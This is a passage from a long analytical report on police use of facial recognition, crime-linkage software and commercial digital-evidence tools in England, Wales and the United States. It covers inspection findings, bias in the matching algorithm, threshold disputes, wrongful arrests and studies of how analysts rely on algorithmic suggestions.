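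The operator and the investigating officer look at the same two photographs, so both can mistake a close lookalike for the person they are looking for. Only corroboration adds new information. It matters even more in England and Wales than in the United States, because police there can usually arrest a suspect without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. The suspect may therefore be detained before anyone outside the police has considered the evidence. In Detroit, by contrast, a magistrate had to sign a warrant before police arrested Robert Williams.

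Police forces ran 252,798 facial recognition searches in 2024, according to POST. That was more than ten times the number in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Forces now make over 300,000 requests a year. In the year to March 2026, two forces made more than 25,000 requests each and several made fewer than 1,000, Biometric Update reported. Forces vary greatly in size, but inspectors also found that they used the technology in different ways.

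It is harder to say how many of these searches succeed. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by the face-recognition vendor CaraComp, the inspectorate found that 74% of searches returned at least one possible match. In Scotland, where police search the same national database, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 57 leads from 3,813 searches, or 1.5%. The two figures probably measure different things. A possible match can be a photograph of the wrong person, whereas the Scottish figure appears to cover only results that police considered worth pursuing. A high rate of possible matches may therefore reflect the software's match threshold more than how often police find the right person.

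### What the inspectors found

The Home Secretary ordered the inspection in November 2025, after tests showed that the national algorithm produced more false matches for some groups than for others. Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. The forces included the Metropolitan Police, which covers most of London, and smaller ones such as Dorset and Gwent. Visits to seven forces can identify problems but can't establish how common they are across the country.

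Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match. Less experienced ones often understood this less well, and some did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Inspectors also found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on a result, which led to "inappropriate investigative action".

Less experienced investigators were also more likely to ask for a search, Biometric Update reports, so matches tend to go to officers who are less likely to know how far to trust them. A more experienced detective may have learned from earlier cases that a convincing lead can be wrong, and may have other ways of finding a suspect. Training doesn't make up for this inexperience. According to the HMICFRS announcement *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, investigators did not always get the training they needed to understand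 the technology's limits. Most of the training is for operators, so the investigator who makes the second check is often less prepared than the operator who made the first.

Some of the problems started before the search, with the images users uploaded. Auditors found that some were blurred and some showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's account of the report. *Facial Recognition*, a web page by the campaign group Liberty, adds that some forces have searched with photofits, composite pictures based on a witness's description. A photofit is a poor search image because the software can only find people who resemble it, and it may not look much like the offender. If the same witness later picks the suspect out of a line-up, the identification adds very little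 evidence, because police found him using a picture based on that witness's memory.

Inspectors also found custody photographs that police should have deleted but had left in the searchable database. These photographs make the database larger, which increases the chance of a false match. They also expose the people pictured to that risk when their photographs should no longer be there.

National rules require each force to audit 1% of its search records. Figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, show how the 43 forces in England and Wales had responded, as LBC reported:

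| Audit result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 forces could show that they had done at least the minimum. The minimum is also very low for a force that makes few searches. A force with 1,000 searches a year has to examine ten. If officers had failed to check the match properly in 5% of its cases, there would be a 60% chance (0.95^10) that the ten included none of them. A force with 25,000 searches would examine 250 and could expect to find about 12. A fixed minimum number of records would work better for small forces than a percentage.

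An audit also depends on what officers write down. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, says the report found that forces were not recording how they used the technology, so someone could become a suspect without a documented reason. The suspect's lawyer would then have difficulty finding out about the search, as Christopher Gatlin's lawyer did near St Louis, learning of it only from a passing mention in a police report.

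The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, found similar gaps when it audited five forces. It rated Greater Manchester Police's compliance on retrospective searches "limited" because the force had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. West Yorkshire Police received the better rating of "reasonable", and the inspectorate later praised its software for managing and analysing searches. The five forces accepted 93 of the ICO's 107 recommendations in full and the rest in part.

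The inspectorate made 16 recommendations. By mid-2027, every force should have a policy, and the College of Policing, which sets training standards, should ensure that national training programmes for investigators cover facial recognition. By the end of that year, forces should collect enough data to judge whether searches help, and the government should have set up independent oversight. The recommendation on investigator training is probably the most useful in the short term, because it concerns the people who decide whether to make an arrest.

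### A survey of the database's users

The Home Office published a survey of Police National Database users alongside the inspection report. About a third of the 779 respondents were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for identification evidence. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, according to Biometric Update.

Only 779 users replied, or 13% of those eligible, which implies that about 6,000 were eligible. Because users chose whether to answer, the figure of one third could be off by much more than the roughly three percentage points expected for a random sample of that size. The true share who were wrong or unsure could be anywhere from about 4%, if every user who didn't reply knew the rule, to about 91%, if none of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone aren't enough to work out where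 in that range the true share falls.

People who answer a survey about facial recognition may know more about it than their colleagues, in which case the result is too optimistic. Users who were unhappy with their training may also have been more likely to reply, which would make the training figure too pessimistic. The Home Office could have learned more by choosing 300 users at random and following up until nearly all had answered.

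Any survey of database users would leave out investigators who receive matches without having access to the database. The inspectors' findings suggest that these investigators know less about the technology, so the survey may understate the problem at the second check. It is still a useful warning about the first check, because more than 250 users were wrong or unsure about a basic rule. That would be worth correcting regardless of what the other 5,000 users know.

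The training result also weakens one of the Home Office's assurances. When it published evidence of bias in the algorithm in December 2025, the Home Office said that police had reissued and promoted their training and guidance to remind users of the manual checks. That reminder is unlikely to have changed much if most users can't remember any training. The result doesn't contradict the Home Office's statement, however, because users can receive guidance without thinking of it as training.

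### Do the searches solve more crimes?

Speed is the clearest benefit. A South Wales Police study found that identifying someone took about 14 days without a face search and usually only minutes with one, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023). That difference can matter greatly when a violent offender is at large. However, the figures only measure how long police took to get a name, not how often the name was right or how much time officers then spent on unproductive leads.

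HMICFRS also credits the searches with reducing the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media. This benefits the people in those pictures, some of whom are innocent. After a public appeal, neighbours who phone the police are the first to judge the likeness.

Inspectors said forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from the searches, and many forces had not collected the data they needed to do so. The inspectorate had earlier urged police to search more, when they were running about 250,000 searches a year, and the chiefs' council had welcomed that advice. The advice may have been right, since searches can help even if forces don't measure the benefit. But unless a force records what happened to each lead, it cannot tell whether to search more often, search only for serious crimes, or spend the money on something else.

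### Who appears in the false matches

The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the national algorithm on stored photographs, without operators or investigators, so its results cover the possible matches the software returns but not how people use them. Raising the threshold removed most of the false matches, and even at 0.90 the software found about 92% of the people on file (see the first section).

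The results behind those averages differed widely between groups. The laboratory calculated a false positive identification rate, the share of searches for someone not on file that return somebody else. A press report in the AI Incident Database gives the rates at one of the lower settings. The separate rates for Black men and Black women show that the high rate for Black people comes almost entirely from women.

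The last two columns of the table apply the formula from the first section to these rates, using two invented values for p, the chance that the person sought is on file. The calculations assume that the software finds 99% of people who are on file, whatever group they belong to.

| Person in the probe image | False positive rate | Leads that are right, p = 0.5 | Leads that are right, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
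| White | 0.04% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 96% | 86% |
| Black | 5.5% | 95% | 82% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 99.6% | 98% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 91% | 71% |

An officer who has mostly searched for white suspects could reasonably conclude that the software is almost never wrong. If that officer then searches for Black women who are probably not on file, nearly three in ten leads could point to the wrong person. Police arrest women less often than men, so female offenders are less likely to have a custody photograph on file. If p, the probability that the suspect has one, were only 0.1, just over half of the leads for Black women would be correct.

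The test database was about a hundredth the size of the national one, so the rates in a real search at the same setting would probably be higher for every group. The Home Office described the problem more mildly, as one that arises "in a limited set of circumstances". That is accurate in that a high enough threshold greatly reduces the bias. It is reassuring only if the police use such a threshold, and the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which one they use.

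### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey made public. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. Biometric Update instead dates both the announcement and the reversal to November 2024.

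While the higher threshold was in force, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The forces regarded this as a loss of leads, but losing a lead matters only if it was correct. The laboratory's figures allow a rough estimate of how many were. If police images were as good as the laboratory's and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, the software would have kept at least 92% of the right matches. Since only 14 searches in 100 still returned anything, no more than about 15 in 100 could have returned the right person before the change. At least about 41 of the original 56 would therefore have returned only strangers.

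Real police images are often much worse, however, and a poor image lowers the right person's score too. Many of the lost matches may therefore have been offenders, and the forces may have had good reason to complain. The percentages fit both explanations. To test them, police could take cases already solved through DNA or other strong evidence and search the original images at both thresholds. If the higher threshold usually still returned the known offender, the forces had lost mostly false matches.

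Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told the two journalists that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The police could reply that failing to identify a rapist is more than an inconvenience, but their reply would be stronger if they knew how many offenders the higher threshold had missed.

The chiefs did not involve the data protection regulator, the ICO, either. The ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, but learned of the bias only in late 2025, more than a year after the chiefs did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing".

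### Alvi Choudhury's arrest

Police justify the lower threshold partly by saying that the two human checks should remove the false matches the software lets through. Alvi Choudhury's arrest shows how both checks can fail. According to Liberty, Thames Valley Police arrested him for a burglary in a town he had never visited. Big Brother Watch says the force held him for nine hours. A week later, after complaining, he learned that a face search had suggested him as a suspect.

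In a letter to Choudhury, the force accepted that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", Liberty Investigates reported. But it denied racial profiling, because officers had assessed the images themselves before arresting him. Choudhury was not reassured, and said the police would come for him if a brown person robbed a bank in Scotland.

The force's argument does not account for how the officers came to be looking at his photograph. Suppose that officers accept 30% of lookalikes, whatever their ethnicity. At the laboratory's rates, they would accept a stranger in 1.2% of searches for Asian offenders who are not on file, compared with 0.012% for white offenders. The search for an Asian offender is still 100 times as likely to make an innocent person a suspect, because the officers' review reduces both rates by the same proportion. In practice, officers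 may also find it harder to tell apart faces of another ethnic group, which could increase the disparity.

Corroboration would have protected Choudhury better than a second look at his face. An officer who searched for other evidence connecting him with the burglary should have found nothing, since he had never been to the town. Police in many of the American cases also failed to look for corroboration. An arrest can be the quickest way to test a lead, for instance when a suspect might destroy stolen goods, but it harms the suspect if they are innocent.

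Nobody knows how many similar cases there have been. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the police chiefs' documents. The inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any, Biometric Update reports. Neither statement is strong evidence that such arrests are rare, because many forces keep poor records and people whom police question and release may never learn that a facial recognition search led police to them. Choudhury discovered the reason for his arrest only by complaining.

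### Live facial recognition in the street

Police also use live facial recognition, in which a camera scans the faces of passers-by and software compares them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. They have to decide before the person walks away, whereas an investigator considering a custody photograph can take days.

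Fussey and Daragh Murray, both then at the University of Essex, observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials and published their findings in 2019. They described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to act on an alert instead of weighing it first. Of the 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse, officers rejected 16 as not credible. In four other cases, the person disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22 people, and identity checks showed that 14 of them were not the person on the watchlist.

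The results are now much better. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police recorded 2,077 alerts, only ten of them false, according to POST. The force made 962 arrests. A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest, because police also look for people who are free but must obey certain conditions. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, for example, they stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

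Better software probably explains much of the improvement, but live searches are also easier in that a watchlist is far smaller than the national database. Computer Weekly reported that the National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's live algorithm at a threshold of 0.6 and found one false match for every 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000 images, and one for every 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. If the risk kept growing in proportion, a search of 19 million photographs with the same software and threshold would produce a false match about 27% of the time. The threshold matters in live searches too, because at slightly lower settings the algorithm produced more false matches for Black people than for white or Asian people.

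Officers in the street can also ask the person who he is. His name and documents do not depend on how much he looks like the man on the watchlist, so they are independent evidence of his identity, and he can often provide them within minutes. In the early trials, officers found 14 mistakes this way that they had not noticed by eye. Asking would not help after a retrospective search, because an innocent man's name would only confirm that he is the person in the custody photograph, not whether he is the person in the footage.

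A false alert can still harm the person it misidentifies. The Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, and he says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He took legal action against the force. Officers who almost always see correct alerts may find it hard to believe someone who tells them the machine is wrong.

The figure of ten false alerts does not include wanted people who walked past a camera without triggering an alert. It also does not show whether the cameras reduce crime. The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the previous year. Without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, it is impossible to tell how much of that fall the cameras caused.

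### A new algorithm and a new law

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the company Idemia to replace the current one for retrospective searches. In December 2025 it planned to begin operational tests early in 2026. In November 2026 it said forces could start to introduce the new algorithm in 2027.

The November announcement calls the algorithm "without bias". In its summary of the laboratory's test, the Home Office said only that, at some settings, accuracy is high and does not differ significantly between groups. The difference matters because police chiefs lowered the threshold in 2024 after forces complained that they were getting too few leads. If that happens again, some of the bias could return with the new software.

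The government plans a law on police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), a new independent body would take over and extend the work of the existing regulators. In extreme cases, the new body could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Developers would have to submit their software to independent tests for bias, and police would have to follow a statutory code of practice.

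One of the proposed rules would allow police to use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people could be in the area. This makes sense for street cameras but matters little for searches of custody photographs, where the main danger is that police will arrest someone without corroborating evidence. Detroit and Indiana already restrict arrest warrants that are based on a face match and a line-up. The code of practice could address this danger in England and Wales by requiring officers to record, before an arrest, what evidence they have that does not depend on the suspect's face.

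## Software that links crimes to a single offender

A face search needs a picture of the offender, and in many investigations there is none. If he also left no fingerprints or DNA, police can still compare the crime with others to see whether one man committed several of them. A correct link lets detectives pool their evidence, such as a description from one victim and part of a number plate from another. A false link can mislead them. If they wrongly attribute two attacks to the same man, they may clear the man who committed the first because he has an alibi for the second.

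In Britain, the National Crime Agency's Serious Crime Analysis Section links serious sexual offences. According to the agency's *Serious Crime Analysis Section*, the unit originated in a review of the hunt for the Yorkshire Ripper, a serial killer of the 1970s. The review showed the need for a national collection of such cases. Police forces must submit a case within 20 working days of the offence, according to the agency's *Serious Crime Analysis Section (SCAS)* (2020). The unit's staff then decide how urgent the case is, code the offender's behaviour and compare the case with others.

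### Linking crimes by hand

An analyst starts from one crime, called the index offence. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The analyst reads the file, lists the behaviours that the offender seems likely to repeat, and searches the database for crimes that share them. The analyst then reads those cases and judges whether the same person could be responsible.

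Linking crimes by behaviour only works if offenders are both consistent, behaving in much the same way each time, and distinctive, behaving differently from other offenders. A burglar who always climbs through open windows is consistent, but so many burglars do this that it hardly helps to identify his crimes. If he also feeds the dog every time, that habit can help an analyst link them.

To compare cases in detail, analysts draw up a behavioural matrix, a grid with a row for each crime and a column for each behaviour. They colour a cell if the offender showed that behaviour in that crime and leave it blank if there is no record of it. The grid often has several dozen columns and sometimes more than a hundred, so filling it in by hand takes a long time.

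*Linking serial sexual offences* tested the two assumptions on 3,364 sexual crimes from five countries, including 668 series. It used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well behaviour separates linked pairs of crimes from unlinked ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen linked pair looks more alike than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, so 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. The result was 86%, but it fell to 79% for unsolved series that only DNA had linked to one person.

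The lower figure is probably the better guide, because an analyst is usually trying to link unsolved crimes. Police may have solved some of the other series because the crimes were so alike. *Understanding the Geography of Rape through the Integration of Data* gives a stronger reason for doubt. When American authorities tested previously untested forensic samples from rape cases, the results showed that serial rapists often attacked both acquaintances and strangers. Their victims also varied in age and sometimes in sex. An analyst who looked only for similar crimes would have missed some of these men's crimes.

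The British database holds about 37,000 cases of sexual offences by strangers, which makes about 684 million possible pairs. Comparing a single offence with all the others, at one minute each, would take an analyst more than 15 working weeks. Analysts therefore search for a few striking behaviours and never see most of the other cases. Some have told researchers that they worry about missing important links.

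Other crimes never reach the database because the victim could not remember enough or did not want to take part in the investigation. Software cannot find these crimes, just as it cannot find an offender who has no custody photograph. For *The Incidence and Characteristics of U.K. Stranger Sex Offenses*, researchers received 4,905 cases from the unit's basic register but only 1,517 from the detailed database used to link crimes.

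### How software scores a pair of crimes

A program first has to turn "similar behaviour" into a number. The most common measure, according to the review of 77 papers in *Methods used to link crimes using behaviour*, include Jaccard's coefficient:

J = a / (a + b + c).

Here a is the number of behaviours recorded in both crimes, b the number recorded only in the first, and c the number recorded only in the second. If the index offence has 12 recorded behaviours, another crime has 10, and they share six, then J is 6/16, or 0.375.

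The formula ignores behaviours that neither offender showed, because counting them would make unrelated crimes look similar. *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network* (Zhan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 91% of the entries in the British data are zeros, which mark absent behaviours. If all behaviours were equally rare and independent of one another, two unrelated crimes would match on about 84% of them, mostly on behaviours that neither offender showed.

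A zero can also mean that nobody recorded the behaviour. The people who code the files sometimes disagree as well. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier research that measured this with kappa, a statistic that is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.62 for the general class of weapon but only 0.19 to 0.34 for the specific weapon. A "machete" in one file and a "knife" in another may be the same object, but the software would treat them as different.

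The program then combines similarity of method with other clues. Judd, Tansell and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Crime Linkage*, call logistic regression the standard technique. With the five features that the National Crime Agency's tool displays, it would look like this:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁m + b₂d + b₃t + b₄h + b₅v.

In this formula, p is the estimated probability that one person committed both crimes. The features are the similarity of method (m), the distance between the crimes (d), the time between them (t), the difference in time of day (h) and the difference in the victims' ages (v). A computer calculates the weights, b₀ to b₅, from past pairs of crimes whose offenders are known. The weight on similarity should be positive and the weights on the other four features negative, since crimes far apart in place or time are less likely to have the same offender.

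Each feature in effect multiplies the odds of a link, and those odds start very low. The 1,165 solved British cases from 2021 to 2025 that Zhan and colleagues studied form 678,030 possible pairs, of which 68 were real links, or about one in 10,000. In an invented example, two crimes share an unusual method, which multiplies the odds by 20, a nearby location, which multiplies them by 15, and the same month, which multiplies them by 5. Together these features raise the odds 1,500-fold, but the chance of a link is still only about 13%.

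A probability estimated from one set of data can therefore be far too high for another. In the data Zhan and colleagues used to develop their model, 1.8% of pairs were linked, about 180 times the share in the later cases. A resemblance that justified a 90% probability of a link in the first set would justify only about 5% in the second.

Zhan and colleagues' own model uses a Siamese network instead of logistic regression. Two identical neural networks each compress one crime into eight numbers. Training moves crimes by the same offender closer together and pushes others apart. The program then converts the distance D between two crimes into a score, exp(−D/β), where β is a constant chosen by the researchers. Two crimes at a distance of 1 score about 0.74. The researchers call this a probability score, but like a face-matching score, it is not a probability, because the formula does not include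 how rare links are.

### How accurate the scores are

Zhan and colleagues trained and tested a model on 11,970 solved cases from 1990 to 2021, using the National Crime Agency's data. The best version reached an AUC of 84%, against 75% for logistic regression. The agency's own tool may use a different model.

Most of that improvement seems to have come from human experts rather than from the network. Analysts and forensic psychologists had drawn up ways of grouping the 446 recorded details into broader categories, for instance by counting car parks at shopping centres and sports complexes as the same kind of place. Without any grouping, the network scored 77%, only two points above logistic regression. The experts' best grouping raised the network's score by another seven points. On a smaller set of simpler cases, logistic regression did slightly better than the network.

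The model did much worse on the cases from 2021 to 2025, with the AUC falling to between 61% and 72%, depending on the grouping. These cases are a fairer test because an analyst always has to link new crimes. The table's last column expresses the false links as the average number of wrong candidates for each index offence, out of 1,164 other cases.

| Grouping of details | AUC | Real links found, out of 68 | False links | Wrong candidates per index offence |
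|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 35 | 174,549 | 300 |
| By agency analysts | 62% | 53 | 399,461 | 686 |
| By psychologists | 72% | 48 | 228,421 | 392 |
| By psychologists, less broad | 66% | 29 | 97,013 | 167 |

The last of these had been the best in the first test, but even there only about one flagged pair in 3,300 was a real link, and the model missed more than half of the links. Zhan and colleagues argue that the model could still cut manual work by up to 80% while keeping over half of the real links, though no version quite did both. The closest version, which combined groupings by analysts and psychologists, flagged 24% of the pairs and found 39 of the 68 links.

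They suggest that the pandemic changed offenders' behaviour and that regular retraining would help. This is plausible, but some of the fall could have other causes, such as changes in how staff coded the cases. The differences between the groupings are also uncertain because there were only 68 links to find.

*Tackling prolific offenders through crime linkage*, a University of Leicester policy briefing from the developers of the agency's tool, reports a much better result: 95 of the 100 pairs the algorithm ranked highest were real links. The briefing does not describe the test. Both results could be right, since a model may easily link a few very similar crimes and do badly on the rest. But 100 pairs is less evidence than it sounds, because a single offender with 15 crimes accounts for 105 pairs and could fill the whole list if his method were unusual.

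An analyst most needs to know how often a real link appears near the top of the list for a given index offence, and neither figure measures this. An AUC of 72% means that a real link outranks 72% of the unrelated crimes on average, so in a database of 37,000 its average position would be around 10,000th. Some links would rank far higher, but an analyst who reads only the first 20 candidates would miss any link ranked below 20th. A useful test would take solved series, use each crime in turn as the index offence, and count how often another crime from the series appeared in the first 20.

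### New York's Patternizr

New York's police had introduced a similar tool, Patternizr, by the end of 2016. Its developers, Chohlas-Wood and Levine, described it in a 2019 paper. An analyst picked a burglary, robbery or serious theft, and the software ranked other complaints by their similarity to it. The software compared the crimes' place, time and method, descriptions of the suspects and the wording of police reports. The developers left out the suspects' race so that the software would not link crimes on that basis.

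The New York City Police Department trained Patternizr on about ten years of patterns that its analysts had identified. In tests, the software rebuilt about a third of past patterns completely and found at least part of about 80%. These results show how well it agreed with earlier analysts, who could have missed patterns or seen some that were not there. If analysts had usually compared crimes within one precinct, for example, the training data would contain few patterns that crossed precinct boundaries, the kind they most need help finding.

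Little public evidence shows how the department uses Patternizr now or whether it has helped solve more crimes. The software is mainly of historical interest, as an early case of a police force using such a tool routinely.

### Six analysts and a ranked list

The National Crime Agency's tool is called LATIS. Before the researchers built it, analysts said they wanted automated help, but also wanted to see how the software reached its predictions and to make the final decision themselves. They also hoped to spend less time reading distressing files.

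LATIS lists crimes by their estimated probability of a link with the index offence. Each crime has five coloured cells beside it, one for each feature, and a stronger colour means the feature contributed more to the score. The analyst can also open a behavioural matrix, which the program fills in from the coded files and which contains no predictions.

In July 2026, Woodhams and colleagues published a study of how analysts used the tool. Six of the unit's staff, including three senior analysts, volunteered and worked on up to three real series they had not seen before. Four completed all three and two completed two, making 16 sessions, most of which lasted 75 to 120 minutes. For each index offence, the screen showed the 20 crimes with the highest scores. Participants could look up the files in their usual databases at any time.

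An eye tracker recorded where on the screen the participants looked, and the program recorded each time they opened the matrix. Two researchers took notes in the room, and the participants filled in questionnaires after every session. The participants found the tool easy to learn and use but disagreed about how useful it was. Their ratings rose from one session to the next, probably because they were getting used to the tool.

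The participants looked most often at the case number, which they needed to find the full file elsewhere. They looked next most often at distance and similarity of method, which contributed most to the scores and which analysts already knew well from their ordinary work. Further down the list, the participants stopped looking at the probabilities but kept looking at distance and method. This suggests that they were assessing the lower candidates themselves instead of dismissing them because of their rank.

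The six participants opened the behavioural matrix 279 times, and in 260 of those they compared the index offence with only one other crime. Woodhams and colleagues interpret this as frequent checking of the software's predictions against established methods. That is a reasonable reading, but participants differed greatly. Four of them accounted for 253 of the openings. One of the others opened the matrix four times in the first session, for 47 minutes in total, but only once in each of the next two, for 19 and 11 seconds. The first case was more complex, so this participant may have sensibly saved time on the later ones, but may also have come to trust the software more.

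The time the window was open is a poor measure of how carefully an analyst read it. In one session it was open for a total of 129 minutes, longer than most sessions lasted, but the analyst may have spent much of that time reading files on another screen.

The matrix is also a weaker check than it seems. It shows the same coded behaviours that a score for similarity of method would normally depend on, so a coding mistake would affect both. An analyst who opens the matrix after seeing a high score is a little like an officer who looks again at the two photographs after a face search. Analysts can find independent evidence in the full case files. The participants' interest in the case numbers suggests they looked there, but the eye tracker could not record what they read.

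A comparison with one other crime can show that two offenders behaved alike, but not whether other offenders behave that way too. The tool also had a spider-web chart, which was meant to help with this by ranking each feature against the whole database. During the study, participants noticed that the chart was wrong. The researchers confirmed the error and discarded the results for the chart.

The analysts reported, without having been warned, that a chart conflicted with the numbers beside it. This is the study's best evidence that they did not simply trust what the software showed them. But this kind of error is easier to spot than a false link between two similar crimes, where everything on the screen may look consistent. The paper does not report how many participants noticed the error or how long it took them.

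The study does not report how often the analysts identified the right crime. Even if they had done so in all 16 sessions, that would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 17%. No group worked without the tool, so the study cannot show whether the software made anyone faster or more accurate. It also did not measure whether the analysts trusted wrong suggestions too much.

The researchers chose series in which at least one real link appeared among the top 20 candidates, so no participant faced a list without a link. They sensibly did not tell the participants this. Lists without a link must be common in practice, since only 116 of the 1,165 solved cases that Zhan and colleagues tested belonged to a known series. The study of LATIS cannot show whether crime analysts would pick a candidate when the list contains no correct answer, as the Australian passport reviewers often did.

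All the participants saw the cases in the same order, so the effects of practice and difficulty are hard to separate. As in the fingerprint studies, they may also have taken more care than usual. The study is still valuable because experiments with working analysts and real cases are rare. It shows that these six people could use the tool without abandoning their usual methods, but it does not show that they used it well.

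### Whether explanations help

Police users often ask for explanations. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 British investigators about a different system. The investigators wanted reports that justified the system's results, and a confidence score for each result. One said he would prefer the software to indicate when a result was uncertain. Participants in the LATIS study also welcomed the coloured cells, though each favourable comment came from a single person.

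People may like an explanation even if it doesn't improve their decisions. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. Participants chose among places that a mock predictive policing system had marked as likely crime sites. Some saw only the system's choice, while others also got an explanation in words, pictures or both.

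Explanations that combined words and pictures increased the retired officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions. No type of explanation helped either group to trust the system only when trust was warranted, and participants often showed confirmation bias instead. The result for professionals is tentative because only about three of the 12 officers were assigned to each of the four versions, but the results from the larger group of ordinary people point in the same direction.

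Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen had already tested Dutch police officers in a 2023 experiment, also with a mock predictive policing system. They varied whether its recommendations agreed with the officers' professional intuition and whether they came with an explanation. The officers tended to trust and follow recommendations that matched their judgement, as Mehrotra and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. The explanations had no measurable effect on trust.

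Neither experiment involved crime linkage, and a prediction about where to send a patrol differs from a link between two past crimes. An explanation may be more useful when the analyst can check it. If LATIS ranks a crime highly because it happened close to the index offence, the analyst can check the distance on a map. A cell showing that similarity of method contributed strongly is harder to assess, because it does not show which behaviours matched or whether they were unusual.

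An explanation can also reinforce what people already suspect. An analyst who thinks two attacks are linked may notice the bright cell for distance and pay little attention to the pale one for method. The cells describe how the software calculated its score, so the explanation can be accurate even when the link is false.

### Sound checking or confirmation bias

The Dutch officers did not follow the software blindly, and the British analysts appear not to have either, which is encouraging with regard to automation bias. But people who accept the software's suggestions only when they fit an existing opinion get little benefit from it. The software then makes them more confident in that opinion without correcting it when it is wrong.

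An analyst can follow a recommendation more readily when it matches their own judgement without being biased. If an experienced analyst and a program reach the same conclusion separately, it is more likely to be right and should carry more weight than one on which they disagree. It becomes a problem when the analyst accepts suggestions they agree with at once and reads the whole file only when they disagree.

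To tell the two apart, researchers would need pairs of crimes for which they knew the answer, such as those that DNA had already linked or shown to be unconnected. Analysts would judge each pair from the files and record their opinion before seeing a suggestion from the software. The researchers would arrange for half of the suggestions that agreed with the analyst's first opinion to be right, and half of those that disagreed. The table shows how often two invented analysts might accept the suggestions.

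| Suggestion | Careful analyst accepts | Biased analyst accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and agrees with first opinion | 95% | 70% |
| Wrong, and agrees with first opinion | 45% | 70% |
| Right, but disagrees with first opinion | 55% | 30% |
| Wrong, but disagrees with first opinion | 5% | 30% |

Both analysts accept 70% of the suggestions that agree with them and 30% of those that do not, so a study that measured only these rates could not distinguish them. But the careful analyst decides correctly on 75% of the suggestions, while the biased analyst does no better than chance, at 50%.

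The experiment should also include index offences with no link in the database, and some analysts should work without the software. The National Crime Agency's unit is small, but each analyst could judge dozens of pairs over several months. Researchers could mix closed cases into routine work to make it harder for analysts to know when they were being tested, provided the analysts had agreed to this beforehand and no test case could affect a live investigation.

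LATIS already recorded which crimes the participants compared in the matrix and for how long. If the participants' first opinions were also on record, researchers could see whether they examined the candidates they favoured as closely as the ones they doubted. Three participants asked for a way to hide columns for behaviours that did not interest them. This would make a grid of a hundred columns easier to read, but would also let an analyst hide the mismatches and look only at the matches. If the tool recorded which columns the first analyst had hidden, a second analyst could restore them before the unit told detectives that it had found a series.

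## Phone-location and Bitcoin tracing software in court

An analyst who doubts a link from LATIS can read the two case files, but investigators cannot always make a similar check on commercial software that connects a named person or service with a crime. Cybercheck, from the Canadian company Global Intelligence, produces reports that place a suspect's devices near a crime scene. Reactor, from the American company Chainalysis, groups Bitcoin addresses that seem to have the same owner and often labels the group with a name. US prosecutors have offered output from both as evidence at trial.

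### What Cybercheck's maker disclosed

Police usually get a phone's past location from a phone company or Google, and they need a warrant to do so. Global Intelligence offered similar information without one. Its founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the company's Cybercheck software uses only public data. More than 700 algorithms supposedly combine names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers into a "cyber profile" of a person, then find the wireless networks that the profile has interacted with, even years earlier. An investigator types in the basic details of a case, and the system produces a report without further human involvement.

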